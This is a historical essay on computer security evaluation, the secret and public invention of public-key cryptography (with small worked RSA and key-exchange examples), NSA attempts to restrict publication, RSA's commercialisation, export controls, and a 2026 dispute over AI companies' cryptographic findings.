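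Lipner, by then the manager responsible, decided that too few customers would buy it. The VAX model it ran on was near the end of its life and slower than newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have obstructed many sales, even to close NATO allies. Most seriously, Digital had built a system for sharing one large computer when customers were moving to workstations. The company knew how to fix these faults, but Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but the kernel never went on sale, so nobody can know who was right.

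### Blacker

The System Development Corporation did earn an A1 for a large project, Blacker, a set of security devices for the military's Defense Data Network. The rating came in 1991, after seven years of work, including five of evaluation. This time the company's mathematicians worked closely with its programmers and caught many problems early. On average they wrote and proved each specification about three times before they found the right level of detail. They did not try to prove the design of the encryption functions, a task the company considered beyond the state of the art.

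Blacker also had a customer from the start, because the Department of Defense sponsored it. Its success is therefore better evidence for direct government contracts than for certification as a way to create a market.

### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in the market for secure systems. A demonstrably secure product took years to build and evaluate, so it was expensive and already dated when it went on sale. Buyers chose cheaper, newer and less secure products. Vendors of secure products then had to recover their costs from few sales, which raised prices further. The centre could not solve this by decree because, unlike an aviation regulator, it had no power to keep unapproved products off the market.

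Government buyers behaved much like other buyers. They issued tenders with strong security requirements, then waived or weakened them. Schell had designed the ranking for procurement officers, but when the Air Force wanted to require B2, one of them refused. He considered the requirement anticompetitive because only Multics had that rating. Other offices asked for A1 when B1 would have been enough, and at least one, to keep its system from becoming obsolete, asked for A2, a class that did not exist. Schaefer could not even persuade the centre's director and most of its office chiefs to use products that the centre had rated.

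Businesses had less reason to buy. Ware thought their main threat was fraud and theft by their own staff, not a well-funded foreign power. They could measure such losses and compare them with the cost of a safeguard, whereas the military could not easily put a price on a leaked secret. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure, and few companies had anything like military clearances. The National Research Council also said that the Orange Book covered data integrity and networks too thinly, and that vendors got no credit for security features it did not list. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to Walker's company rather than keep marketing it.

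Mandatory controls could frustrate military users too. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model for secure email and found it almost unusable.

### "C2 by '92"

The higher classes had few buyers, so the centre began promoting a lower one, C2. In 1987 a federal committee required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92".

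| Year | C1 | C2 | B1 | B2 | B3 | A1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1985 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1986 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1987 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1988 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1989 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1992 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
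| 1993 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1994 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 1995 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 1996 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1997 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1998 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **All years** | **1** | **32** | **28** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **76** |

Lipner thinks the campaign worked, because the number of evaluations rose and government customers found it hard to buy an operating system without a C2 rating. If so, the effect came late, since the centre completed only seven C2 evaluations from 1988 to 1992, against 18 in the six years after the deadline. The figures include repeat evaluations of new versions, so they overstate the number of different products.

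A rating could also mean less than it seemed to. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a stand-alone computer with its floppy drives disabled.

### The Common Criteria

The centre accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes. A company that sold in both the United States and Europe then needed two evaluations.

Foreign experts, especially in Britain, also disliked that the Orange Book combined security functions with assurance, meaning the strength of the evidence that the functions work. Simple devices are the easiest to verify, but they could not earn a high grade without the elaborate functions of a B3 system. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced the American and European ones in the late 1990s, largely separated functions from assurance.

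In its early years the new scheme still involved heavy documentation and frequent interpretations. Independent researchers were by then finding flaws in many commercial products, and according to Lipner, evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. The member countries eventually concluded that examining designs in detail brought no benefit, and they turned to narrow specifications of security features, with tests that each feature works. In early 2014 the American body that ran the scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that it would test only specific features.

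### Judging the programme

Chokhani (1992) lists three goals for the evaluation programme: to make trusted commercial products widely available to the government, to advance the state of the art, and to teach secure design to government managers and computer manufacturers.

Lipner thinks the programme failed to produce a rich supply of high-assurance systems and that its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. In his view, the government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, and the Orange Book led researchers and vendors into unproductive work, such as mandatory security and excessive documentation. Lipner was the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel, so he had a stake in the claim that demand was too low, but SCOMP's sales support it.

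Schaefer also regrets the outcome, but he blames much of it on how the centre ran its evaluations. He argues that slow, overcautious rulings drove vendors away by making the cost of an evaluation unpredictable. He still defends Schell's ordered classes, and thinks that even sophisticated buyers will struggle to compare the many custom profiles possible under the Common Criteria. Faster evaluations would have helped vendors, but Honeywell's marketing staff were estimating demand for an A1 rating, and at 5 percent extra a formal proof would have been hard to justify even with a quick evaluation.

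The programme's defenders have a better case on basic security. Faigin's *Musings on a Book of Orange* (2013) argues that the push for C2 strengthened Windows NT, the basis for later versions of Windows. A veteran of the period who replied to Faigin called the evaluations "essentially a failure" as a source of products, but a tremendous success as education. Evaluators taught vendors' engineers, who took the knowledge with them when they changed jobs, and the industry gained a common vocabulary.

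Lipner agrees that C2's features are now common, but doubts that anyone can know whether vendors would have added them anyway. The veterans' account is still plausible, because vendors could add C2's features to existing products. A1 usually required them to design a new system around a kernel and then prove the design.

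## Secrecy and publication: public-key cryptography was invented twice

Between 1970 and 1974, three men at GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography and kept them secret. Researchers at Stanford and MIT, who knew nothing of this work, published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. The published version went on to protect online banking and shopping, while the secret version led to no commercial product. The mathematics was almost the same, so the difference in outcome must come from who knew about it and what they wanted it for.

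### GCHQ's non-secret encryption

James Ellis worked at CESG, the branch of GCHQ that protected the British government's communications. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the vast quantities of secret keys they needed. Nobody looked for a way to do without these keys, because it seemed obvious that the receiver must know something an eavesdropper doesn't in order to read a message the eavesdropper can't.

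Ellis changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from October 1944. The report, by an unnamed author, proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise they had added. The scheme was impractical, but it worked without a shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether ordinary written messages could be encrypted the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that they could.

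The proof treats encryption as looking up numbers in three enormous tables, which anyone may own. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message in the second table and sends back the result, z. The receiver then looks up z together with k in the third table, which is built to give the original message. If the first two tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work out k from x, and the third table is useless without k. In modern terms, x is the public key and k is the private key.

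Ellis described this in a secret report in January 1970 and called it non-secret encryption. The tables would have been too large to build, so GCHQ needed a formula to replace them.

### Cocks's method and RSA

Clifford Cocks, a colleague of Ellis's, supplied a formula in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In what follows, "mod" means the remainder after division, so 17 mod 5 is 2. With small numbers, the method works like this:

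1. The receiver chooses two primes, P = 3 and Q = 11, and sends the sender their product, N = 33. (P must not divide Q − 1, and Q must not divide P − 1.)
2. The sender raises the message to the power N and takes the remainder mod N. If the message is 2, the sender transmits 2³³ mod 33, which is 8.
3. The receiver finds a number that gives 1 mod Q − 1 when multiplied by P. This is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 and 21 mod 10 = 1. The receiver also finds a number that gives 1 mod P − 1 when multiplied by Q. This is 1, because 11 mod 2 = 1.
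4. The receiver calculates 8⁷ mod 11 = 2 and 8¹ mod 3 = 2. The only number from 0 to 32 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, the original message.

The method works because of a theorem of Fermat's about primes. Raising a number to the power 11 doesn't change its remainder mod 11, so adding 10 to a positive exponent doesn't either. The sender raises the message to the power 3 × 11, which mod 11 is the same as raising it to the power 3. The receiver raises the result to the power 7, which makes the total exponent 21. Since 21 is 1 plus two tens, the result mod 11 is the same as the original message. The same argument works mod 3.

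An eavesdropper sees 33 and 8 but needs 3 and 11 to find the decrypting exponents. Anyone can factor 33, but in the 1970s nobody knew a practical way to factor the product of two 100-digit primes.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described nearly the same method in a technical memo dated 4 April 1977. In their version, RSA, the receiver chooses the encrypting exponent, e, and then finds a decrypting exponent, d, such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1) × (Q − 1), which here is 20. If e = 7, then d = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21. The message 2 is encrypted as 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, and the receiver decrypts it as 29³ mod 33 = 2. Cocks's method is the special case in which e = N.

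Ellis considered the differences superficial, but one of them affects how fast the sender can encrypt. In Cocks's scheme, the sender raises the message to the power N. With two 100-digit primes, N has about 200 digits, so this takes roughly 1,000 multiplications of 200-digit numbers, even with the shortcut of repeated squaring. With RSA, the receiver can choose primes that allow e to be 3, and the sender then needs only two multiplications. Decryption remains slow, though Cocks had already sped it up by working with P and Q separately, as in step 4. RSA programmers later used the same trick.

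RSA can also produce digital signatures. To sign the message 5, the owner of the private key calculates 5³ mod 33 = 26. Raising 26 to the public exponent confirms the signature, since 26⁷ mod 33 = 5.

### Agreeing on a key

Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, wrote up a different approach in January 1974. It works like sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and sends it, the receiver adds a second lock and returns it, the sender removes the first lock and sends it again, and the receiver removes the second. In the actual scheme, the locks are exponents, which can be removed in either order.

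Williamson later found a simpler method, in which two people create a shared key instead of sending a message. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the base 2 and the modulus 11.

1. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends Bob 2³ mod 11 = 8.
2. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends Alice 2⁴ mod 11 = 5.
3. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power and gets 5³ mod 11 = 4.
4. Bob raises Alice's number to his secret power and gets 8⁴ mod 11 = 4.

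Both have calculated 2¹² mod 11 and can use the answer, 4, as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 5 must work out which power of 2 produced one of them. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and it becomes extremely hard when the modulus has hundreds of digits. Diffie and Hellman published the same method in *New Directions in Cryptography*, and it bears their names.

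### Who was first

| Idea | In secret | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Exchanging messages with removable exponents | Williamson, January 1974 | — |
| Agreeing on a key with exponents | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
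| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

GCHQ's claim to have been first is strongest for Cocks's method, because his dated paper is more than three years older than the MIT memo. Its claim to the simple key exchange depends more on memory. Williamson wrote it up two months after Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea of public keys at a conference, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

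The NSA knew of the British work. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". Its writer concluded that Diffie and Hellman had now made the technique public. In July 1976, Ellis had judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work, but they had a working method about a month later.

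Some NSA officials have claimed that the agency had the idea first. Inman, while director, put the date a decade before Diffie and Hellman. At a conference in 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA official, traced the invention to a June 1962 order from President Kennedy about locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. But ordinary encryption can operate such locks, and nobody has produced an NSA paper from the 1960s that describes a public key. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, considered the question open. The October 1976 memorandum counts somewhat against the claim, because its writer credited Williamson with first describing the technique based on logarithms.

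### Why the secret version reached no product

GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Until then, no company could build on it and no outside mathematician could improve it. Ellis had defended the secrecy, arguing that cryptography, unlike most sciences, is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because GCHQ and the NSA could have built equipment for themselves. Schneier writes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography was the STU-III, a secure telephone of the 1980s. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so there may have been earlier ones that are still secret. But if Schneier is right, two agencies with money and expert staff went about a decade without using the technique.

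Cost was probably one reason. The calculations were demanding for 1970s electronics, and Williamson called his 1976 paper "Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption". Schneier gives another reason. An army distributes keys down its chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to write securely to strangers. Businesses often need to, and they also need digital signatures, an idea that Schneier thinks never occurred to the British.

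Ellis began with the problem of managing keys, so Schneier goes too far in claiming that the British never saw their invention as a way to do that. But the armed forces already had a system, though a troublesome one, for distributing keys, while the businesses that Diffie and Hellman had in mind did not.

Publication also attracted far more attention than a classified report could. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people requested the technical report, according to a history of the dispute in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The military benefited too. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a declassified NSA history, Johnson (1998) writes that the STU-III adopted the RSA technique for exchanging keys.

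### The grants behind the open work

Government agencies that funded university research helped pay for the open invention. Hellman and Rivest both had NSF grants, and the Office of Naval Research also supported the work on RSA. As Johnson explains, no law stopped one part of the government from funding research that could end another part's monopoly.

The NSF let the NSA comment on the technical merits of cryptography proposals, and the NSA reviewed and approved the application for the grant that funded Rivest's work. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The agency missed it even though some of its staff already knew of the British work, which shows how hard it can be to tell from a grant proposal where research will lead.

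In April 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran mathematical and computer research at the NSF, to discuss the problem. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the agency any control over future grants. The Office of Naval Research, which was part of the military, was easier to persuade. It promised Inman, who became the NSA's director that July, that it would coordinate such grants with the agency.

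When Adleman applied to the NSF for a grant in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the research instead. Adleman protested, fearing that the results would be classified, and the NSF eventually funded the work. The NSA later set up its own grant programme for cryptography, and Hellman was among the first to apply.

### The Meyer letter

On Inman's first day as director, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. Meyer warned that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control weapons exports, also covered papers on encryption. On this reading, publishing one without government approval could be a crime.

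Meyer didn't mention working for the NSA, but reporters at *Science* found out. Their stories led to accusations that the agency was secretly intimidating researchers, and the Senate decided to hold hearings. Johnson, who was writing for the NSA, maintains that Meyer acted alone. But he also admits that the agency was "hunting diligently" for ways to keep cryptography from becoming public, and that its officials had discussed using the arms regulations.

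Hellman was already fighting the NSA over the key length of DES, a new federal encryption standard, when he asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. He had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not say. In a memo to the lawyer, he accepted that secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too and that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security.

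The lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that publication was legal, but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman remembers him adding that if a court found Hellman guilty, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz also advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 the students stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and nobody was prosecuted.

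### The failed bill and voluntary review

Inman asked a group of senior NSA staff what to do about public cryptography. They offered three options: do nothing, seek new legislation, or try to win voluntary cooperation. One part of the agency favoured doing nothing, because a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better encryption.

Inman tried legislation first. The agency's chief lawyer, Daniel Silver, drafted a Cryptologic Information Protection Act, which would have let a new board restrict the spread of sensitive work for up to five years. Violators would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Johnson calls the draft "basically dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and President Carter was giving the Department of Commerce responsibility for encryption that did not involve national security.

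Inman then tried persuasion. At the University of California, Berkeley, he spent an hour arguing with hostile professors, in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf". The discussion improved when Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked the professors how they would deal with the problem if Inman was telling the truth and publication did endanger national security. They wanted an intermediary that both sides trusted, and the American Council on Education, a university association, agreed to organise talks with NSF money.

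The talks led to a five-person board to review papers before publication, with NSA members in the minority. Researchers could choose whether to submit their work. George Davida, a computer scientist who had testified to Congress against the NSA's role, opposed any controls, but Hellman voted for the plan. The reviewers asked for few changes, and most were easy to make. In one case the NSA helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

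The mild results suggest that review did little harm to research, but they don't show that it protected any secrets. Authors could decide what to submit, and the most important ideas were already in print. The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

### How the fears turned out

In 1979 Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned in the agency's own journal that public-key methods would hamper its analysts and teach the rest of the world about cryptography. Inman later recalled that the methods had spread much more slowly than he expected, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption: "You had a supply but no demand for it." Publication had made the technique available to everyone, but it took a patent and a start-up company to bring RSA to market.

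By 2014 Inman had changed his mind about the policy. He said that if he had the decision again, he would worry less about protecting the NSA's ability to eavesdrop and more about how quickly companies could get good encryption. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter design data as evidence that weak security outside government could damage national security. Hellman had made much the same argument to Stanford's lawyer in 1977.

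Hellman also had regrets. He still thought he would have done most of what he did, but admitted that he had acted out of ego and looked for justifications afterwards. A documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb made him see how dangerous it could be to make decisions that way.

### The December 2026 request

The dispute returned in December 2026, this time involving cryptographic discoveries at AI companies. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, advised people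 to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another family of public-key methods.

The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. The NSA disputed these accounts on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

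Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause in research. In their view, finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

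Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser thinks researchers should be careful about what they disclose but should not slow down. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a pause would not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her article have their own reasons to oppose a pause.

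The history supports her view on containment. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman independently found Cocks's method less than four years after he did, and two AI companies have separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. A pause at those companies might reduce the risk of theft, but it would not stop a rival from making the discovery independently.

The case for publishing is weaker than it was in 1976, though. Diffie and Hellman published a way to protect messages, and anyone who learned it became safer. The companies are withholding ways to break encryption that people still depend on. Publishing these methods would help attackers until organisations replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, but they have given no date for releasing the methods.

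## How public-key cryptography got into commercial products

RSA became public in 1977, but few commercial products used it until web browsers did in the mid-1990s. A shortage of customers delayed its adoption for longer than patents, export rules or a government alternative did.

### RSA Data Security before the web

MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977 and received it in September 1983, according to Rivest's *On the growth of cryptography* (2026). Rivest, Shamir and Adleman founded RSA Data Security, which obtained an exclusive licence from MIT. Adleman became president, though none of the three knew much about business.

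Computers of the time could barely run RSA. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ronald L. Rivest* (2017), Rivest recalls that a VAX minicomputer sometimes needed half an hour to find a large prime. The inventors had designed a chip to run RSA in 1980, but it could not be manufactured reliably. The company planned to sell secure telephones, but it had trouble with its chip supplier and found that the market was elsewhere. A car-parts maker asked about using RSA in door locks, on the condition that it cost less than 10 cents.

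By 1986 the company was nearly bankrupt. Its new head, Jim Bidzos, looked for venture capital and found none. In Stipp's *Fortune* profile *Techno-Hero or Public Enemy?* (1996), Bidzos recalls that investors summed up his plan by saying that there was no market, that he meant to create one by promotion, and that the world's largest intelligence agency wished his company didn't exist.

Bidzos turned the company towards software. According to the timeline in Bidzos's *Inside the Encryption Wars* (2022), the company released BSAFE, a toolkit of encryption routines that other companies could build into their products, in July 1987. That same year, Lotus signed a licence for Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents within an organisation. The small firm writing Notes had been experimenting with RSA without knowing about the patent. Digital, Novell, Apple, Sun and Microsoft had also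 signed licences by the end of 1991.

Even these customers brought in little money. In *Patented secrecy* (*Forbes*, February 1995), Garfinkel counted more than 300 products containing RSA's technology, but RSA had only 35 employees and annual revenue of $5 million to $10 million. Cylink, which sold encryption equipment under Stanford's patents on Diffie and Hellman's work, had 200 employees and sales of about $30 million. One of Cylink's customers could measure its problem, because foreign competitors kept underbidding it by tiny amounts on huge projects, and it knew that someone was tapping its lines.

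### Secure connections on the web

The web gave ordinary people a reason to send secret information, such as credit card numbers, to strangers. Netscape licensed RSA's technology in 1994 and used it in the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a protocol for encrypting the traffic between a browser and a website. SSL's successor is Transport Layer Security (TLS). Stipp reported that by November 1996 RSA's software was in about 90 million copies of various programs. Security Dynamics, a maker of security devices, had bought RSA that July for $259 million in stock.

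In the RSA version of SSL, a browser opened a secure connection like this:

1. The browser sends the site a random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The site chooses a method and replies with its own random number and a certificate, which contains the site's name and public key.
3. The browser checks that the certificate is genuine and in date, and that it names the site the user asked for.
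4. The browser makes up a secret number, encrypts it with the site's public key and sends it.
5. Both sides calculate the same conventional keys from the secret and the two random numbers. Each then sends a check value based on all the earlier messages, so that the other can detect tampering.
6. Both sides use those keys for the rest of the conversation, because conventional encryption is much faster.

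The current version of TLS replaces step 4 with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the site signs its part of the exchange to prove its identity. Someone who later steals the site's private key still can't decrypt previously recorded traffic.

Step 3 deals with a problem that encryption alone can't solve. Someone who controls the wireless network in a café could intercept a customer's request to a bank and reply with their own public key. The customer would then have an encrypted connection to the attacker instead of the bank. Loren Kohnfelder, an MIT undergraduate, proposed certificates as a remedy in a 1978 thesis that Adleman supervised. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted party, that a particular key belongs to a particular owner.

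On the web, organisations called certificate authorities check applicants and sign their certificates. Browser makers build the authorities' public keys into the browser so it can verify the signatures. RSA Data Security created Verisign to do this work in 1995. Bidzos wanted it to be a separate company because he thought the public would not trust an authority controlled by RSA or any other single company.

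In general, any certificate authority that a browser trusts can sign a certificate for any site, so one careless authority makes the whole system vulnerable. In 2011 intruders obtained false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. Attackers could then intercept traffic to trusted services such as Gmail, according to APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026).

### The patents

American companies needed a licence to use RSA until September 2000, when the MIT patent expired. In 1990 RSA Data Security and Cylink pooled the MIT and Stanford patents in a partnership and warned potential users not to use the technology without paying. Cylink sued RSA Data Security in June 1994, alleging that the RSA patent was invalid, and the partnership ended in 1995 after a long arbitration.

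The patents also complicated the government's plans. In 1991 NIST proposed a federal digital signature standard that the NSA had designed. Anyone could use it without royalties. It could not encrypt messages, which suited the NSA. Bidzos argued that it infringed the pooled patents. In 1993 he also acquired rights to a patent held by the German mathematician Claus Schnorr, which might cover the standard. The government nearly agreed to let the partnership charge private users up to $1 per key per year, but dropped the deal after public objections. In May 1994 it declared the standard available, and that October it offered to help defend contractors the patent holders sued.

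Free software developers had no revenue from which to pay royalties. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program that used RSA without a licence. Americans had no licensed version until 1994, when MIT released one for non-commercial use only.

Foreign companies provide a rough test of how much the patents mattered. RSA's inventors published the method before MIT applied for its patent, which ruled out protection in most other countries, so companies there could use it for free. Yet a Commerce Department and NSA study of January 1996, cited in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), found no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. This suggests that free use of RSA was not enough to bring it into everyday products, though the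 comparison is imperfect because American companies dominated the software business anyway.

The patents probably delayed large American companies only a little, because they could buy a licence once they had a use for one. They delayed free software for longer. American businesses could not legally run free web servers with RSA encryption without a licence until 2000, about six years after Netscape had shown what the technique was useful for.

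### Supply without demand

Inman said there was a supply of encryption but no demand. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the 1970s the only buyers apart from governments were drug dealers. Rivest's account of RSA's early years fits this. He says the company had no real competitors but also no market worth competing for, and that most of its work was explaining to people why they might want the product.

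Encryption is also hard to sell one customer at a time. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) point out that it requires heavy spending at the start, while most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone has it. A company that bought secure email in 1986 could send secure email only to the few others that had done the same. Netscape avoided this problem by putting encryption in a browser that people wanted for other reasons.

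Slow computers and a lack of demand explain most of the 17-year gap between RSA's invention and Netscape's licence. No American law stopped companies from selling strong encryption within the United States during that time, and RSA's owners were eager to license it. Once the web arrived, tens of millions of people had the software within about two years, while the patents and export controls were still in force.

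### Export limits

American law classed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a licence that named the product and the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. This was awkward for a software company that sold through dealers and didn't know who its customers were. The government made exceptions, notably for products that banks used to move money.

In 1992 the U.S. government and the software industry agreed on a quicker export procedure for mass-market software with secret keys of at most 40 bits. Any public keys used to exchange those secret keys could be at most 512 bits long. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

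A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to recover the key to an order sent to Netscape's online shop. The search took eight days. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. At that speed, the computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

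The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened security in the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit keys, but the version it offered for download had 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient. The rules were supposed to favour products that only verified users' identities, but most sites that distributed Kerberos, an MIT login system, still removed all its encryption code to avoid trouble.

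### The arguments over export

Senior intelligence officials told the council that encryption would eventually reduce what they could intercept, and that they wanted to delay this. At the council's request, the NSA declassified a statement that intercepted communications had been worth tens of billions of dollars to American industry in recent years. Stipp gives the example of a $6 billion Saudi contract for weapons and aircraft. Intercepts helped expose alleged French bribes, and the aircraft order went to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas instead of Airbus.

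The government also had reason to worry about encryption it could break. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. It can record every encrypted message for later if there are only a few, but if there are many, even weakly encrypted messages would overwhelm the storage.

Software companies replied that they made about half their sales abroad and that foreign competitors would take the business. Writing a second, weaker version of a program cost little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. Trusted Information Systems, which Walker had founded, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996 and argued that the foreign ones were as good as the American ones.

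The council was less impressed by the foreign products. It looked at manuals and brochures for some of them and found serious mistakes; one British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. It thought the export limits had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, because few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. But it could not separate this effect from customers' lack of interest, since Americans seldom used encryption either.

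Even so, the council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and it recommended looser controls. Its verdict carried weight because many of the 16 panel members had worked for the government, and 13 had received security clearances for the study and seen the secret evidence.

Some companies looked for a compromise. In 1996 Lotus gave the international edition of Notes a 64-bit key but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to try about 17 million times as many keys.

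The export rules thus delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by about five years, from Netscape's first browsers until the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. Online shopping went ahead without delay, using weak keys.

### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to shape the products themselves. In 1992 NSA officials learned that AT&T planned to sell a telephone that scrambled conversations with DES, the federal encryption standard. The agency was already developing an alternative, the Clipper chip, which had a stronger 80-bit key but allowed the government to decrypt conversations. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key in two parts, and investigators with a court order could obtain both.

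On 13 October 1992 the director of the FBI called AT&T's chief executive about the "problem" with the DES phone. According to an official memo that Stipp quotes, the executive said he could support an accommodation. AT&T had its own reasons to agree, because it was about to start work on a federal contract worth up to $15 billion and the government would let it export phones containing Clipper.

The White House announced Clipper in April 1993, and computer companies protested loudly. AT&T was the only large company to adopt it. Clipper may have kept one telephone with strong encryption off the market, but it did little to delay encryption elsewhere. The dispute even helped RSA, because reporters covering it kept quoting Bidzos. A former government official complained to Stipp that "fighting the NSA turned out to be a great business move."

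### Bernstein and the end of the limits

The export rules also left unclear whether publishing a program counted as exporting it. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year after PGP spread abroad, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not object.

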